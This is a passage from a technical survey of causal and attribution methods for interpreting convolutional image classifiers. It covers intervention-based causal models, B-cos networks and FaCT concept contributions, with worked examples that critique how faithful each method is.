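Slightly altering the hair photos changed the cluster assignments far more often than the network's decisions, which raises further doubts about reading a path as the route to a decision. When Kroeger and Bindschaedler shifted the photos by up to 5% and rescaled them by up to 10%, without rotation, an average of 22% of the cluster assignments changed, while accuracy fell from 100% to 92%. They interpret this as an early warning that the network's internal activity is drifting. It could also mean that many images lie near the border between two clusters and that crossing it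 makes little difference to the later layers.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler acknowledge that their paths provide "layer-wise statistical correlation as opposed to causal, neuron-specific guarantees", but some of their interpretations are causal. One path for grey hair contains mostly men in formal suits, and they write that clothing and hair shade very likely guided the network's decision. However, men with grey hair may wear suits more often in celebrity photos. Suits would then fill the cluster even if the network ignored them. Replacing the suit with a T-shirt in the same photo would distinguish between the two explanations.

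## Causal models built from interventions on the network

Knowing which features occur together isn't enough to tell whether a feature contributes to the car detector, as a wheel might, or merely appears in the same pictures, as a road might. Some researchers therefore intervene on the network, record what happens, and fit a small causal model to the results. The model should then predict the effect of changing a feature without running the network again.

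### Structural causal models and do(x)

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable. The equation gives the variable's value in terms of its parents, which are the variables that influence it directly, and an outside term that the model doesn't explain:

variable := function(parents, outside term)

The sign := marks a one-way assignment. We can sometimes infer a1 from b, but that doesn't make a1 depend on b.

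*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes how a feedforward network fits this definition. The image is the only outside input, each layer is a function of the one before it, and nothing inside the network is random. In the small example network, the image determines a1, a2 and a3, and the two formulas determine b and c. The wheel and the road usually agree because both depend on the image.

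An intervention replaces an equation in the causal model. For example, do(a3 = 1) replaces the equation that normally determines a3 with a3 = 1 and leaves every other equation unchanged. Ablation is an intervention of this kind.

A causal Bayesian network has the same arrows but uses tables of probabilities instead of equations. The probability of a complete set of values is the product of P(variable | parents) over all the variables. Intervening on x removes x's own factor from the product:

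P(other variables | do(x = x′)) = product of P(variable | parents) over all variables except x, with x fixed at x′

In the example network, b has a probability of 0.25 overall and 0.45 on images with a road, but setting a3 = 1 leaves it at 0.25. Setting a1 = 1 raises the probability to 0.50, because it adds a wheel wherever one was missing, so b then depends only on the window.

*CRAFT* (2026), a study of medical models that process images and text, gives the general rule that when two variables share a hidden common cause, the observed value is the causal effect plus a bias. For the road, the observed value of 0.45 is the 0.25 we would get by intervening plus a bias of 0.20.

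Causal models can also address counterfactual questions, such as whether b would have been active on this particular image without the wheel. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) defines these as questions that change one thing and hold all other external factors fixed. Anyone with access to the network can do this by running the same image again with that change. A Bayesian network needs further assumptions to answer them, because its tables only describe how often outcomes occur.

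### Known directions and missing causes

In a feedforward network, the direction of any influence between features is known because the network computes later layers from earlier ones, whereas in medicine or economics it is often hard to tell which of two variables influences the other. The wiring also shows all the possible parents of every feature.

By contrast, *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), which studies image generators, infers a causal graph from feature activity. It records whether each feature is among the most active for a sample, then applies the PC algorithm, a standard method for inferring causal arrows from patterns of dependence. Finding the direction of the arrows in a convolutional classifier doesn't require this step.

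When researchers summarise a layer of 512 channels in a dozen concepts, the omitted channels still affect the later layer, and a causal model can wrongly assign their effects to concepts that tend to occur with them. Suppose a model includes a3 and b but leaves out a1, and is fitted to observational data in which b has a probability of 0.45 when a3 is 1. Since the model contains no common cause of a3 and b, setting a3 is equivalent in it to observing a3. It therefore predicts that do(a3 = 1) raises b's probability by 0.20, when the true effect is zero.

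Adding interventions to the data may not correct this. Suppose the researchers set a3 to zero on a random 10% of images and fit a single table to all the results. Every image with a3 = 1 is unaltered, so the entry for a3 = 1 is still 0.45 and the predicted effect is still 0.20. The entry for a3 = 0 rises only from 0.05 to 0.09, when it should be 0.25. The researchers would have to compare altered images with unaltered ones to notice that a3 has no effect. If the model included a1 and a2, the single table would be correct, because b responds to its true parents in the same way however they got their values.

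### Concepts from autoencoders

Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) developed an early causal model of this kind for convolutional networks in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*. They point out that a network is already a causal model of itself, with neurons as its variables, but that knowing a certain neuron caused the network to detect a pedestrian is of little use to people. They therefore look for a smaller set of concepts.

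To find them, they insert three or four autoencoders at different depths. An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses the activations into a code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activations from it. Here the code is a set of maps, and each map serves as a concept. Training uses two reconstruction losses:

shallow loss = sum of absolute differences between the original and rebuilt activations

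deep loss = KL divergence between the network's output probabilities with the original and with the rebuilt activations

KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. Harradon and colleagues give the deep loss much more weight and add terms that favour sparse and smooth maps. They train the shallowest autoencoder first, insert it into the network, and then train the next one.

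The deep loss helps keep the right features. If the code for the example network had room for only two numbers, the shallow loss, much like principal component analysis, would favour a mixture of a1 and a3, while the deep loss would favour a1 and a2, the only features that affect b and c.

But the deep loss lets the rebuilt activations differ from the originals as long as the final answer stays the same. Each encoder has three convolutional layers of its own, so it could combine wheel and window features into a car concept itself. The graph would then show a car concept at a depth where the network detects only wheels and windows.

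Harradon and colleagues intervene on the codes by setting whole maps to zero. They expect the decoder to turn the altered code into activations with natural correlations, which would avoid the artificial states that direct ablation can produce. The idea is sensible, but they report no check that the decoded activations resemble real ones.

To collect data, Harradon and colleagues ran images through the network and set each concept map to zero independently with a probability of 0.1. They then averaged each map into one number, sorted the numbers into two bins, and fitted a Bayesian network in which every concept depends on all the concepts in the level before it. The shallowest concepts depend on the image's labels. The researchers applied the method to VGG-19 on bird photographs, and to VGG-16 and a six-layer network on the Inria collection of pedestrian images.

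They say that two bins were enough to maximise the probability of the data. If they compared raw probabilities, this criterion favours coarse bins, even though finer bins preserve more information. For example, a value spread evenly over its range has a probability of 1/2 of falling in a given bin when there are two equal bins, but only 1/4 when there are four.

### The expected causal effect

Harradon and colleagues compare the model's prediction after an intervention with its prediction without one:

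effect of setting x = P(outcome | do(x), Z′) − P(outcome | Z′)

expected causal effect = sum over the values of x of P(x | Z) × effect of setting x

Z is the evidence about the image, and Z′ leaves out everything downstream of the feature. The table lists the feature with the largest effect at each level of VGG-16, averaged over the pedestrian images. Level 0 is nearest the image.

| Level | Feature | Expected causal effect |
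|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.175 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.097 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.057 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.028 |
| 0 | 27 | 0.017 |

Harradon and colleagues describe feature 3 at level 3 as a person's outline, and on one photo its effect reached 0.13. Another feature at that level responds to feet, but its effect was only 0.0007, so they suggest that visible feet may matter little to the classification.

Each effect in the table is between 50% and 59% of the one above it. The network may rely more on its later features, but the causal model could also produce this pattern. It reduces every map to high or low, so it loses information at each level, and the predicted effects of early features would fade even if the network passed them on in full. Harradon and colleagues had zeroed the same maps in the network, so they could have compared the predicted changes with the actual ones, but they report no such comparison.

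The formula also gives odd results when there is no evidence. In the example network, setting a1 to 1 raises b's probability by 0.25, and setting a1 to 0 lowers it by 0.25. Each value occurs half of the time, so the expected effect is zero, the same as for the inert road. The expected effect is zero for every feature where setting and observing give the same predictions. The numbers for the whole pedestrian dataset therefore depend on the evidence used for each image, and the researchers don't specify what that was.

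With evidence from a single image, the score separates causes from non-causes, but it can give equal causes different values. On the image where all three earlier features are 1, the wheel (a1) has an effect of 0.10 on b, the window (a2) has 0.50 and the road (a3) has 0. The wheel and the window play identical roles in the formula for b. The wheel scores lower because the evidence includes the road, and given the road, the model already assigns a wheel a probability of 0.9.

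### Conditions for matching the network

Harradon and colleagues state two conditions that the concepts should ideally meet. The concept model and the neuron model should give the same joint distribution of inputs and outputs, and still agree when someone intervenes on the input. Hesse and colleagues similarly describe the goal of explanation as finding a simpler causal model that preserves the relationships relevant to the task.

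Neither condition covers interventions on the concepts themselves, which the expected causal effect is supposed to predict. Suppose a3 equalled a1 on every possible image. A model in which b depends on a2 and a3 would meet both conditions perfectly, because it would give the right answer for every image and every change to an image. But it would predict that do(a3 = 1) raises b's probability from 0.25 to 0.50, when this intervention has no effect on b.

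*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), which studies a language model, makes the related point that a causal model with no internal structure is trivially faithful, and each piece of structure added to it is another way for it to be wrong. Comparing inputs and outputs can't show whether the added structure is right.

The experiments don't verify either condition. The deep loss trains the autoencoders towards the first, but Harradon and colleagues don't report how often the outputs agreed. In any case, the loss applies to the network with autoencoders inserted, before the averaging and binning. The second condition, about input interventions, can't be tested in the fitted model because its variables include the labels in place of the image. Harradon and colleagues call the work an early investigation, and their evidence consists of example pictures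 and the list of effects. Testing whether the model correctly predicts the result of zeroing a concept on new images would be more informative.

### Regressions between filters

*Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference* (Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues, 2018) keeps every filter as a variable, so it doesn't need to find concepts. It reduces each filter's map to its norm and fits a linear regression that predicts this norm from the norms of all the filters in the preceding layer. Probability tables would be too large, because a filter that depends on 256 others would need 2²⁵⁶ entries even if each of those were only on or off.

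Before fitting the causal model, they randomly zero 10% of the filters in a layer and record the effects downstream. This helps distinguish the effects of two filters that nearly always activate together. If a3 always equalled a1, it would be impossible to tell from ordinary data which of them b depends on, but zeroing one at a time would reveal it.

On the example network, a linear regression that includes all three earlier features handles the road correctly, even without interventions. It gives a3 a slope of 0 and gives a1 and a2 slopes of 0.5 each. But the slopes are the same for b and c, so the model can't represent the difference between an AND and an OR. The norm also discards all information about where a pattern appears in the image.

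To validate the model, Narendra and colleagues measured how accurately the fitted equations classified images from CIFAR-10. The last column of the table gives the smallest share of images on which the network and the equations could have disagreed, given their accuracies.

| Network | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of the equations | Minimum disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 91.0% | 90.2% | 0.8% |
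| ResNet-32 | 92.4% | 72.7% | 19.7% |
| LeNet-5 | 70.6% | 83.0% | 12.4% |

They consider these results satisfactory. But accuracy measures agreement with the correct labels, and an explanation should match the network's predictions, including its mistakes. The equations for LeNet-5 are more accurate than LeNet-5 itself, so they can't describe it closely. Even for VGG-19, the disagreement could be as high as 18.8% if the equations and the network made their mistakes on different images.

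The result for VGG-19 is also puzzling. A chain of linear equations is equivalent to a single linear equation, so if the equations received only the norms from VGG-19's first layer, each prediction would be a linear function of 64 numbers. Such a function is very unlikely to classify 90% of CIFAR-10 correctly. Perhaps each step received values recorded from the real network. In that case, the test checks each step separately and doesn't show whether the model carries the effect of an early change through to the output.

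In another experiment, they reduced each filter to a single yes-or-no value. The best method predicted these values with an average accuracy of 98.7%, yet the complete model classified images less accurately than random guessing.

Narendra and colleagues then used the regression model to rank filters. They set one norm at a time to zero in the equations and recorded how much the equations' accuracy dropped. In the first layer of VGG-19, for example, filters 15, 11 and 20 ranked as the most important and 8, 55 and 10 as the least. They didn't test this ranking by removing the filters from VGG-19 itself. They did plot accuracy as real filters were removed, but in order of variance instead of this ranking.

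They argue that a causal model avoids the computation needed for ablation, which they describe as removing a component and retraining the network. But they ask what happens when a filter's response is set to zero, which can be tested without retraining. VGG-19 has about 5,500 convolutional filters, so they could have answered the question directly by running the test images through the network once per filter.

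### Cutting connections

In *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues (2024) intervene on the connections between features rather than the features themselves, which can isolate one route through the network. If feature a1 feeds both b and c, cutting its connection to b leaves c unchanged, while zeroing a1 could change both.

They start from a class and work backwards. For each node in the last hidden layer, they set the weight that leads to the class to zero and measure the change in the class score over images of that class:

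treatment effect = class score with the connection cut − class score with the connection intact

A t-test then checks whether the average effect differs from zero at the 5% level. Nodes with a significantly negative effect are critical, because the score drops without them, while those with a significantly positive effect are harmful. In the next layer down, the method cuts all of one node's connections to the critical nodes at once, measures the class score again, and continues layer by layer to the first.

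Ahmad and colleagues' graph for LeNet and the handwritten digit 3 has three critical channels in the first convolutional layer and eight in the second. The graph for the digit 8 has the same three channels in the first layer and only four of those eight in the second. We would expect this overlap if digits share simple strokes.

The edges in the drawing don't show which later feature a node contributed to, because the method cuts all of the node's connections to the critical nodes together and measures the effect on the class.

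A statistically significant effect is also not necessarily an important one. The network is deterministic, so the test only measures variation between images. If cutting a connection lowers the score by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03, 100 images are enough to make the effect significant (t = −3.3). A node can therefore count as critical even if its effect is tiny.

Ahmad and colleagues checked the stability of their graphs in 1,000 runs on each of four ImageNet classifiers, weakening the connections by different amounts instead of cutting them. Between 98% and 100% of the nodes that appeared in any run appeared in every run, so the choice of nodes depends little on the strength of the intervention. This stability doesn't show that the graphs are accurate, because a method could make the same mistake every time.

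In another test, they masked the critical neurons for each of ten ImageNet classes, starting with those that had the largest effects. Accuracy on the class fell drastically before they had masked 20% of these neurons. Even masking half of them removed at most 3.8% of a network's neurons on average, so the method finds small sets of neurons that the network needs to recognise the class. However, they didn't mask random or equally active neurons for comparison, or test whether the network could recognise the class using only the critical neurons.

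The computation is manageable for a few classes. With 100 images, Ahmad and colleagues needed 23 seconds for LeNet and almost three hours for ResNet50V2. To save time in the larger networks, they skipped the 10% of weights whose norms were closest to the layer's average, because they expected these weights to be similar to one another. This may omit some causes, since a filter with an average norm can still be essential to a class.

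### Causal maps of whole layers

*Neural Networks Decoded* (Diallo, Belle and Patras, 2024) presents TRACER, a method that builds a causal model whose nodes are groups of layers. TRACER replaces parts of the image with a baseline value, runs the altered images through the network, and records the output of every layer. It then compares the layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the same images produce similar outputs in both layers. Neighbouring layers whose CKA exceeds a threshold form one causal node.

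For one handwritten digit, AlexNet's eight recorded layer outputs formed a chain of four causal nodes. Across a sample of digits, a map with two intermediate nodes covered about 85% of the images, one with three covered 99%, and one with four covered all of them.

TRACER links adjacent groups by definition, so the four nodes had to form at least a chain. The analysis could only have discovered links between groups further apart, and it found none.

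TRACER also never changes anything inside the network, so it can't show whether the effect of blanking out a wheel travelled through a wheel detector. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) also changes the image, using a generative model to alter one concept at a time. It measures how a concept affects the classifier's output, so it doesn't need a graph of the inner layers.

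High similarity between layers in the same group doesn't show that they are redundant or that the first can stand in for all of them, though Diallo and colleagues infer both. If one layer simply rotates the activations of the layer before it, the two layers have a similarity of 1 under the linear version of CKA that they define. But the next layer was trained on the rotated activations and would fail on the originals.

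They also used the maps to design smaller networks, which they trained on the same digits. The smallest was 99.42% smaller than AlexNet and reached 99.48% accuracy, compared with AlexNet's 99.64%. This is useful for compression and suggests that AlexNet is much larger than the task requires. But it is weak evidence for the causal maps, because a small network designed without them might do equally well on such an easy task.

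### Choosing interventions that separate explanations

More recent work looks more closely at whether a causal model predicts the results of untried interventions. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) start with all the candidate models that fit the observations. They look for an intervention on which two candidates disagree, carry it out on the real system, and discard the candidates that predicted the result incorrectly. They set a limit on how far an intervention may depart from the observed values, and stop when no intervention within that limit separates the remaining candidates.

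If the correct model was among the candidates, every remaining candidate is then guaranteed to predict all interventions within that limit correctly. Khanzadeh and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee this from observations alone, even with unlimited data, when some of the relevant combinations never occur.

In the version of the example network where a3 always equals a1, the candidate models would include one in which b depends on a1 and a2, and another in which b depends on a3 and a2. Setting a3 to 0 on an image with all three features distinguishes them, because b stays active under the first model and switches off under the second.

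Khanzadeh and colleagues used images of three coloured digits in which the ink colour indicated the digit's size. Convolutional networks trained on 60,000 examples made no mistakes on new images of the same kind. When the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks' outputs differed from labels based on shape in 26% of cases, which the accuracy test had not revealed. Labels based on colour differ from those based on shape equally often. Certifying what a network perceived took an average of 13.6 interventions per image.

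The guarantee fails if the network uses a route that none of the candidates includes. When a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, the procedure could issue a wrong certificate with no sign of a problem. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69% of these certificates. The method also becomes computationally demanding. Deciding whether a separating intervention exists within a given budget is NP-complete, so no efficient general algorithm is known. The method works best on models with a few well-chosen variables, but those models are the most likely to leave something out.

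One way to reduce that risk is to choose the variables by their effects. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander and Alaoui (2026) apply sparse autoencoders (which describe each input with a few active code entries) to hidden neurons' contributions to the output rather than to their activations. In the example network, a3 contributes nothing to b or c, so it would drop out before anyone fitted a graph. Melander and Alaoui report that the resulting patterns gave them more control over the outputs of image classifiers.

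*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) concludes that statistics computed from activations can help to find candidate features, but that claims about an intervention need evidence from that intervention. In its experiments, a researcher would select different features depending on which kind of evidence they used.

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) shapes the causal effects of concepts during training by adding losses that control how strongly each concept drives the output. These supplement the losses for the task and for recognising the concepts. Intervening during training gives the researchers more influence over the effects than they would have in a finished network. They still have to assume that their list of concepts includes the key factors behind the output, so an omitted cause remains a problem.

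## Networks designed so that feature contributions add up exactly

Researchers can also train a network so that each later feature is exactly the sum of contributions from earlier features. These contributions serve as connection scores, so researchers don't need to fit a second model to the network.

In an ordinary network, the biases prevent this. As Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) explain in *B-cosification*, a network of linear layers and ReLUs in effect multiplies each image x by a matrix and adds a constant:

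output = W(x) x + b(x)

Both W(x) and b(x) depend on the image, because the image determines which ReLUs are open. W(x) is the gradient, so gradient times activation leaves out the constant b(x), like the −3 in feature b of the small example network.

Removing the biases would make the sum exact, but Arya and colleagues point out that networks without biases can be much less accurate, and that people often still can't make sense of W(x). The designs in this section are meant to solve both problems.

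### The B-cos transform

An ordinary unit computes the weighted sum w · x, which equals the length of the weights times the length of the input times the cosine of the angle between them. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, scale the weights to length 1 and raise the cosine to a power B:

B-cos(x; w) = ‖x‖ × |cos(x, w)|^B × sign of cos(x, w)

With B = 1, this is still a weighted sum. With B = 2, the most common choice, an input at 60 degrees to the weights (a cosine of 0.5) produces a quarter of the maximum output instead of half. The maximum is ‖x‖, and the unit reaches it only if the input points in the same direction as the weights. Training therefore pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in the images, which makes W(x) look like a recognisable object when plotted. A higher B strengthens this pressure but slightly lowers accuracy, which fell on CIFAR-10 from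 93.8% with B = 1.25 to 92.4% with B = 2.5.

The transform can also be written as a weighted sum whose weights depend on the input:

B-cos(x; w) = (|cos(x, w)|^(B−1) × ŵ) · x

Here ŵ is w scaled to length 1. The expression in brackets gives the weights that the unit applies to this particular input. Stacking them for all the units in a layer gives a matrix, and the next layer multiplies the result by a matrix of its own:

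output = W̃_L(a_L) × … × W̃_2(a_2) × W̃_1(x) × x = W(x) x

The terms a_2 to a_L are the inputs to the later layers. For a given image, all these matrices are fixed, and their product is a single matrix, W(x). An input's contribution is its value times its entry in W(x). The same calculation works from any inner layer to any later one, so it can score connections between channels as well as the contributions of pixels.

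Each contribution is a product, so an input of zero contributes nothing. Black pixels are zero in the usual colour encoding, so Böhle and colleagues add three channels that hold one minus the red, green and blue values. They also remove the ReLUs, max-pooling and normalisation layers. The table compares their networks with the ordinary versions on ImageNet.

| Network | Accuracy of the ordinary version | Accuracy of the B-cos version |
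|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.0% | 69.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.3% |
| Inception-v3 | 77.3% | 75.4% |

The losses in accuracy are modest, although training and running the networks took up to 60% longer. The accuracy gap is wider against an ordinary ResNet-50 trained with an improved recipe. Arya and colleagues list 80.9% for that network and 75.9% for the B-cos version.

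### Sparse autoencoders without biases

A B-cos network gives exact contributions for its channels, but a channel can still be polysemantic. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a sparse autoencoder to a trained B-cos network. It uses the networks released with *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) and leaves their parameters unchanged.

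The encoder of a sparse autoencoder represents the activations at one position as a long list of numbers, called codes, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each code by its own fixed direction and adds up the results. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues treat each code as a concept, meaning a feature that is a direction across channels. Their convolutional networks have 8,192 or 16,384 concepts in a layer, but the encoder keeps only the 16 or 32 largest codes at each position. All classes share the same concepts, so a wheel concept can count towards both a school bus and a jeep.

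Encoders normally have biases:

code = ReLU(encoder weights × activations + bias)

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues remove the encoder's biases so that the whole code can be traced back to earlier features. With a weighted sum of 0.7 and a bias of 0.3, for example, the code is 1, and 30% of it comes from no earlier feature. They also remove the decoder's biases, which would add a constant to the rebuilt activations that belongs to no concept.

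The sum may still include a constant in another form, though. In the early layers, the researchers found a small set of concepts that are active on every image. They suspect that these represent average activity, which the autoencoder needs in order to reconstruct anything. If so, these concepts act much like a bias. The sum is exact, but part of it comes from concepts that provide little information about the particular image.

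### From a class score back to a curve

Let U be the codes for an image and V the decoder's directions. The rebuilt activations are VU, and the remaining B-cos layers multiply them by a matrix that depends on them:

logit = W(VU) × VU

Multiplying W(VU) by V gives one weight for each concept at each position. The terms can then be grouped by concept:

contribution of a concept = sum over positions of its weight × its code

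logit = sum of the contributions of all concepts

In one picture of a school bus, an early concept for the colour yellow accounts for 4.3% of the "school bus" logit. In another example, the network labelled a basketball picture as volleyball, with logits of 3.0 for basketball and 3.7 for volleyball. Concepts for balls, jerseys, sports shirts and limbs contributed to both classes. The mistake can be examined precisely because each logit is the exact sum of its concepts' contributions, so the differences between each concept's contributions to the two classes must add up to the 0.7 gap.

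The percentages in the basketball example are shares of the positive contributions only. If the positive contributions add up to 10 and the negative ones to −6.3, the logit is 3.7, and a concept with 10% of the positive total contributes 1.0, or 27% of the logit.

To trace a later concept, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues put a second autoencoder in an earlier layer and use the later concept in place of the class:

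later activations = intermediate layers applied to the rebuilt earlier activations

activation of a later concept = sum over positions of ReLU(encoder weights × later activations)

The ReLU and the rule that keeps only the largest codes both multiply each value by 1 or 0. For a given image, both are therefore part of the matrix, and the later concept's activation is a sum of contributions from the earlier concepts. In the published example, a curve concept contributes 2.9% of a wheel concept's activation.

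The 2.9% is a share of the wheel's activation summed over the whole map. The logit can weight some positions more than others, so multiplying 2.9% by the wheel's share of the "school bus" logit wouldn't give the share that the curve contributes through the wheel.

### Where the reconstruction error goes

FaCT passes only the activations rebuilt by its autoencoder to the next layer, so the concepts explain all of the network's output. An autoencoder never rebuilds activations perfectly, and the error changes that output. If the network kept using the original activations, the concepts would leave the part of the output due to this error unexplained.

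The same is true with two autoencoders. The later layers receive only what the earlier autoencoder rebuilt, so the earlier concepts account for the whole activation of the wheel concept. The cross-layer sum is exact, but only for the network that contains both autoencoders. Without the earlier one, the wheel concept's activation would be somewhat different.

Errors can also build up across layers. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues trained the autoencoders on activations from the original B-cos network, so a later autoencoder receives slightly unfamiliar input when an earlier one is in place. They report accuracy with one autoencoder at a time. On ImageNet, it was less than 3% below that of the B-cos network in every layer they highlight, and the delay was under 0.2 milliseconds per image. The accuracy loss and delay could be greater for a graph that covers several layers.

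### Additivity and the effect of removal

An exact sum is easy to mistake for a prediction of what happens when a feature is removed. Suppose a B-cos unit with B = 2 detects cars and has weights of 0.6 for wheels and 0.8 for windows. The input is also 0.6 for wheels and 0.8 for windows. Input and weights point in the same direction, so the cosine is 1 and the contributions are

wheel: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

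window: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

The contributions, 0.64 from the window and 0.36 from the wheel, add up to the output of 1. Without the window, the weighted sum falls to 0.36, and the cosine falls to 0.6 because the input no longer matches the weights. The output is then 0.36 × 0.6 = 0.216, a drop of 0.784. Removing the wheel instead lowers the output by 0.488. These drops differ from the contributions because removing a feature changes the unit's effective weights, which are held fixed when the contributions are calculated.

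There can also be more than one way to divide an output exactly. For example, if the input is 0.8 for wheels and 0.6 for windows, the output is 0.92, and several methods divide it between the two features without a remainder.

| Score | Wheel | Window | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos contribution | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Output divided in proportion to the squared inputs | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
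| Drop when the input is removed | 0.54 | 0.63 | 1.17 |

Gradient-times-activation scores add up to a B-cos unit's output because doubling all the unit's inputs doubles its output. Scores based on the squared inputs also add up to the output, although they don't use the unit's weights, so additivity alone is weak evidence of faithfulness. A better argument for the B-cos contributions is that they use the weights the unit applied to this input. Even so, the contributions of the wheel and the window are equal here, although removing the window lowers the output more.

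A feature can also affect the output while contributing zero. If the unit has a weight of 1 for wheels and 0 for roads, and receives an input of 0.8 for wheels and 0.6 for roads, the wheel contributes 0.64 and the road contributes 0. The output is therefore 0.64. Removing the road raises it to 0.8, because the remaining input points in the same direction as the weights. A weight of zero meant that the road had no influence in the small example network, but in a B-cos network any active input that doesn't fit the weights lowers the output, and the list of contributions doesn't show this.

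The rule that keeps only the largest codes has a similar effect. A later concept whose code is slightly too small to be kept has an activation of zero, so all contributions to it are zero. But removing an earlier concept might shrink one of the larger codes enough for the later concept to be kept instead.

The exact sum guarantees that the list of contributors is complete. The later layers of a FaCT network receive only the codes, so two images with the same codes must get the same logits. An omitted channel therefore cannot influence the output, whereas it could in the causal models that summarise a layer in a few concepts. But the guarantee holds only for the full set of concepts. A graph that shows only a curve's 2.9% contribution to a wheel leaves out nearly all of the sum.

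The guarantee also depends on the set of concepts. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues trained autoencoders for the same layer of DenseNet-121 but let them keep 8, 16 or 32 codes, the resulting concepts had a similarity of 0.76 in an early layer and 0.70 in the last, where 1 would mean identical concepts. Each version gives an exact sum for its own network, so one can't tell from exactness which set is right.

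### Deleting concepts

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested whether contributions at least rank the concepts well. They took eight test images from each of 50 ImageNet classes, deleted concepts from the most to the least important, and recorded how fast the logit and the accuracy fell. A steeper fall means a better ranking.

FaCT compared its concept contributions with two measures from earlier work, saliency and Sobol indices. Saliency uses the gradient of the logit. Sobol indices, computed by switching many random combinations of concepts on and off, estimate how much of the variation in the output each concept causes. For both DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50, the FaCT contributions produced the steepest falls, with the largest advantage in the early layers.

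Some of that advantage came from the concepts that are active on every image, since deleting only a few of them made accuracy collapse. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues repeated the test in the early layers without deleting these concepts. Accuracy no longer collapsed, but their ranking was still the best, which makes the result much more convincing.

The competing measures were at a disadvantage, however. Gradient times activation would have been a harder test than saliency, since Cheng and colleagues had found that it predicts the effects of ablations much better than the gradient alone. The Sobol estimates used too few samples. An earlier method used 32 sets of random combinations for a handful of concepts, while Parchami-Araghi and colleagues could run only four for thousands of concepts, and even those took more than 32,000 runs per image.

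The test also measures only effects on the class, so it supports the claim that yellow matters for "school bus" better than the claim that curves matter for wheels. The evidence for the second claim is the algebra, but the single-unit example shows that a correct contribution can differ greatly from the effect of removal.

### Whether people can understand the concepts

Knowing a concept's exact contribution explains little if nobody can interpret the concept. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use the C²-score to measure how consistent a concept is across images. They rely on DINOv2, a separate image model, because human part labels don't cover concepts such as grass or a helmet. For each image, they average DINOv2's features over the pixels that contributed to the concept. They then calculate how similar these averages are across images and subtract the similarity for randomly chosen regions.

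| Network and layer | B-cos channels | FaCT concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, last block | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| DenseNet-121, third block | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-34 trained on birds, third block | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-34 trained on birds, last block | 0.32 | 0.58 |

The concepts are clearly more uniform than the channels, as measured with DINOv2. But the score measures whether another network represents the highlighted regions similarly, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. A classifier could use a feature that groups things DINOv2 separates, and that feature would score badly even if the explanation were correct.

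In a study, 38 volunteers rated concepts from DenseNet-121 from 1 to 5 after seeing the ten images that most activated each one. Every volunteer's ratings of the late-layer concepts correlated positively with the C²-score, and for 20 of them the correlation was above 0.7. The volunteers also found the FaCT concepts far easier to interpret than the channels, in both early and late layers.

Another part of the study tested whether highlighting the pixels that contributed to a concept helps. Different participants saw the same images with and without the highlighting. Highlighting raised the ratings of early concepts by about half a point on average. In the most striking cases that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues present, the rating for an upward-facing curve rose from 1.8 to 4.3, and the rating for another concept rose from 2.0 to 5.0.

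The size of this effect is uncertain because the plotted comparison includes only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without highlighting. With 38 people in ten groups, about four people rated each version, so some of those low scores were probably due to chance. A new group would tend to rate such concepts higher even if the highlighting made no difference. Highlighting plausibly helps with curves and backgrounds, which are hard to spot in a whole photograph, but comparing all the concepts would better measure how much.

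### A different network gets explained

The explanation describes the redesigned network, so it is of limited use to anyone who wants to understand an existing classifier. Arya and colleagues reduce the work of redesigning by starting from ordinary trained networks. They show that an ordinary network is equivalent to a B-cos network with B = 1 and biases. To convert it, they set B to 2 and remove the biases, then train it further because these changes disrupt its predictions.

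The converted networks were often as accurate as the originals. An ordinary ResNet-50 went from 76.1% to 76.5%, although the better-trained version fell from 80.9% to 77.3%. Networks with similar accuracy can still work differently. The ordinary ResNet-50 and its converted version could disagree on as many as 47% of images if they never misclassified the same one.

The conversion seems to change more than the notation. Arya and colleagues arranged images of different classes in a grid and measured what share of the positive contribution to a class fell on the correct image. For ResNet-18, the share was 21.4% before the conversion and 87.6% after it, using the same kind of calculation for both. When they kept the biases, the share reached only 47.2%. The clearer explanations therefore come from a network that further training has changed, so they can't be taken as a description of the original.

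Researchers who need to explain an existing network have to accept some error in the explanation. Kim, Kim and colleagues, for instance, use sparse autoencoders to replace the computations of existing vision transformers with simpler ones between interpretable features. Concept graphs for ordinary convolutional networks, such as the Visual Concept Connectome, leave the network unchanged, but their connection scores don't add up to the later feature's activation.

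## Testing a traced graph by intervening on the network

Researchers test a finished graph of an ordinary convolutional network by switching off parts of the network and checking whether the results fit the graph, because they can't confirm the graph by arithmetic alone.

### Keeping the graph and removing it

The simplest tests treat the graph as one unit. To test sufficiency, researchers keep the graph's features and replace the activations of all the others. To test necessity, they replace the graph's features and keep the rest. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses one formula for both:

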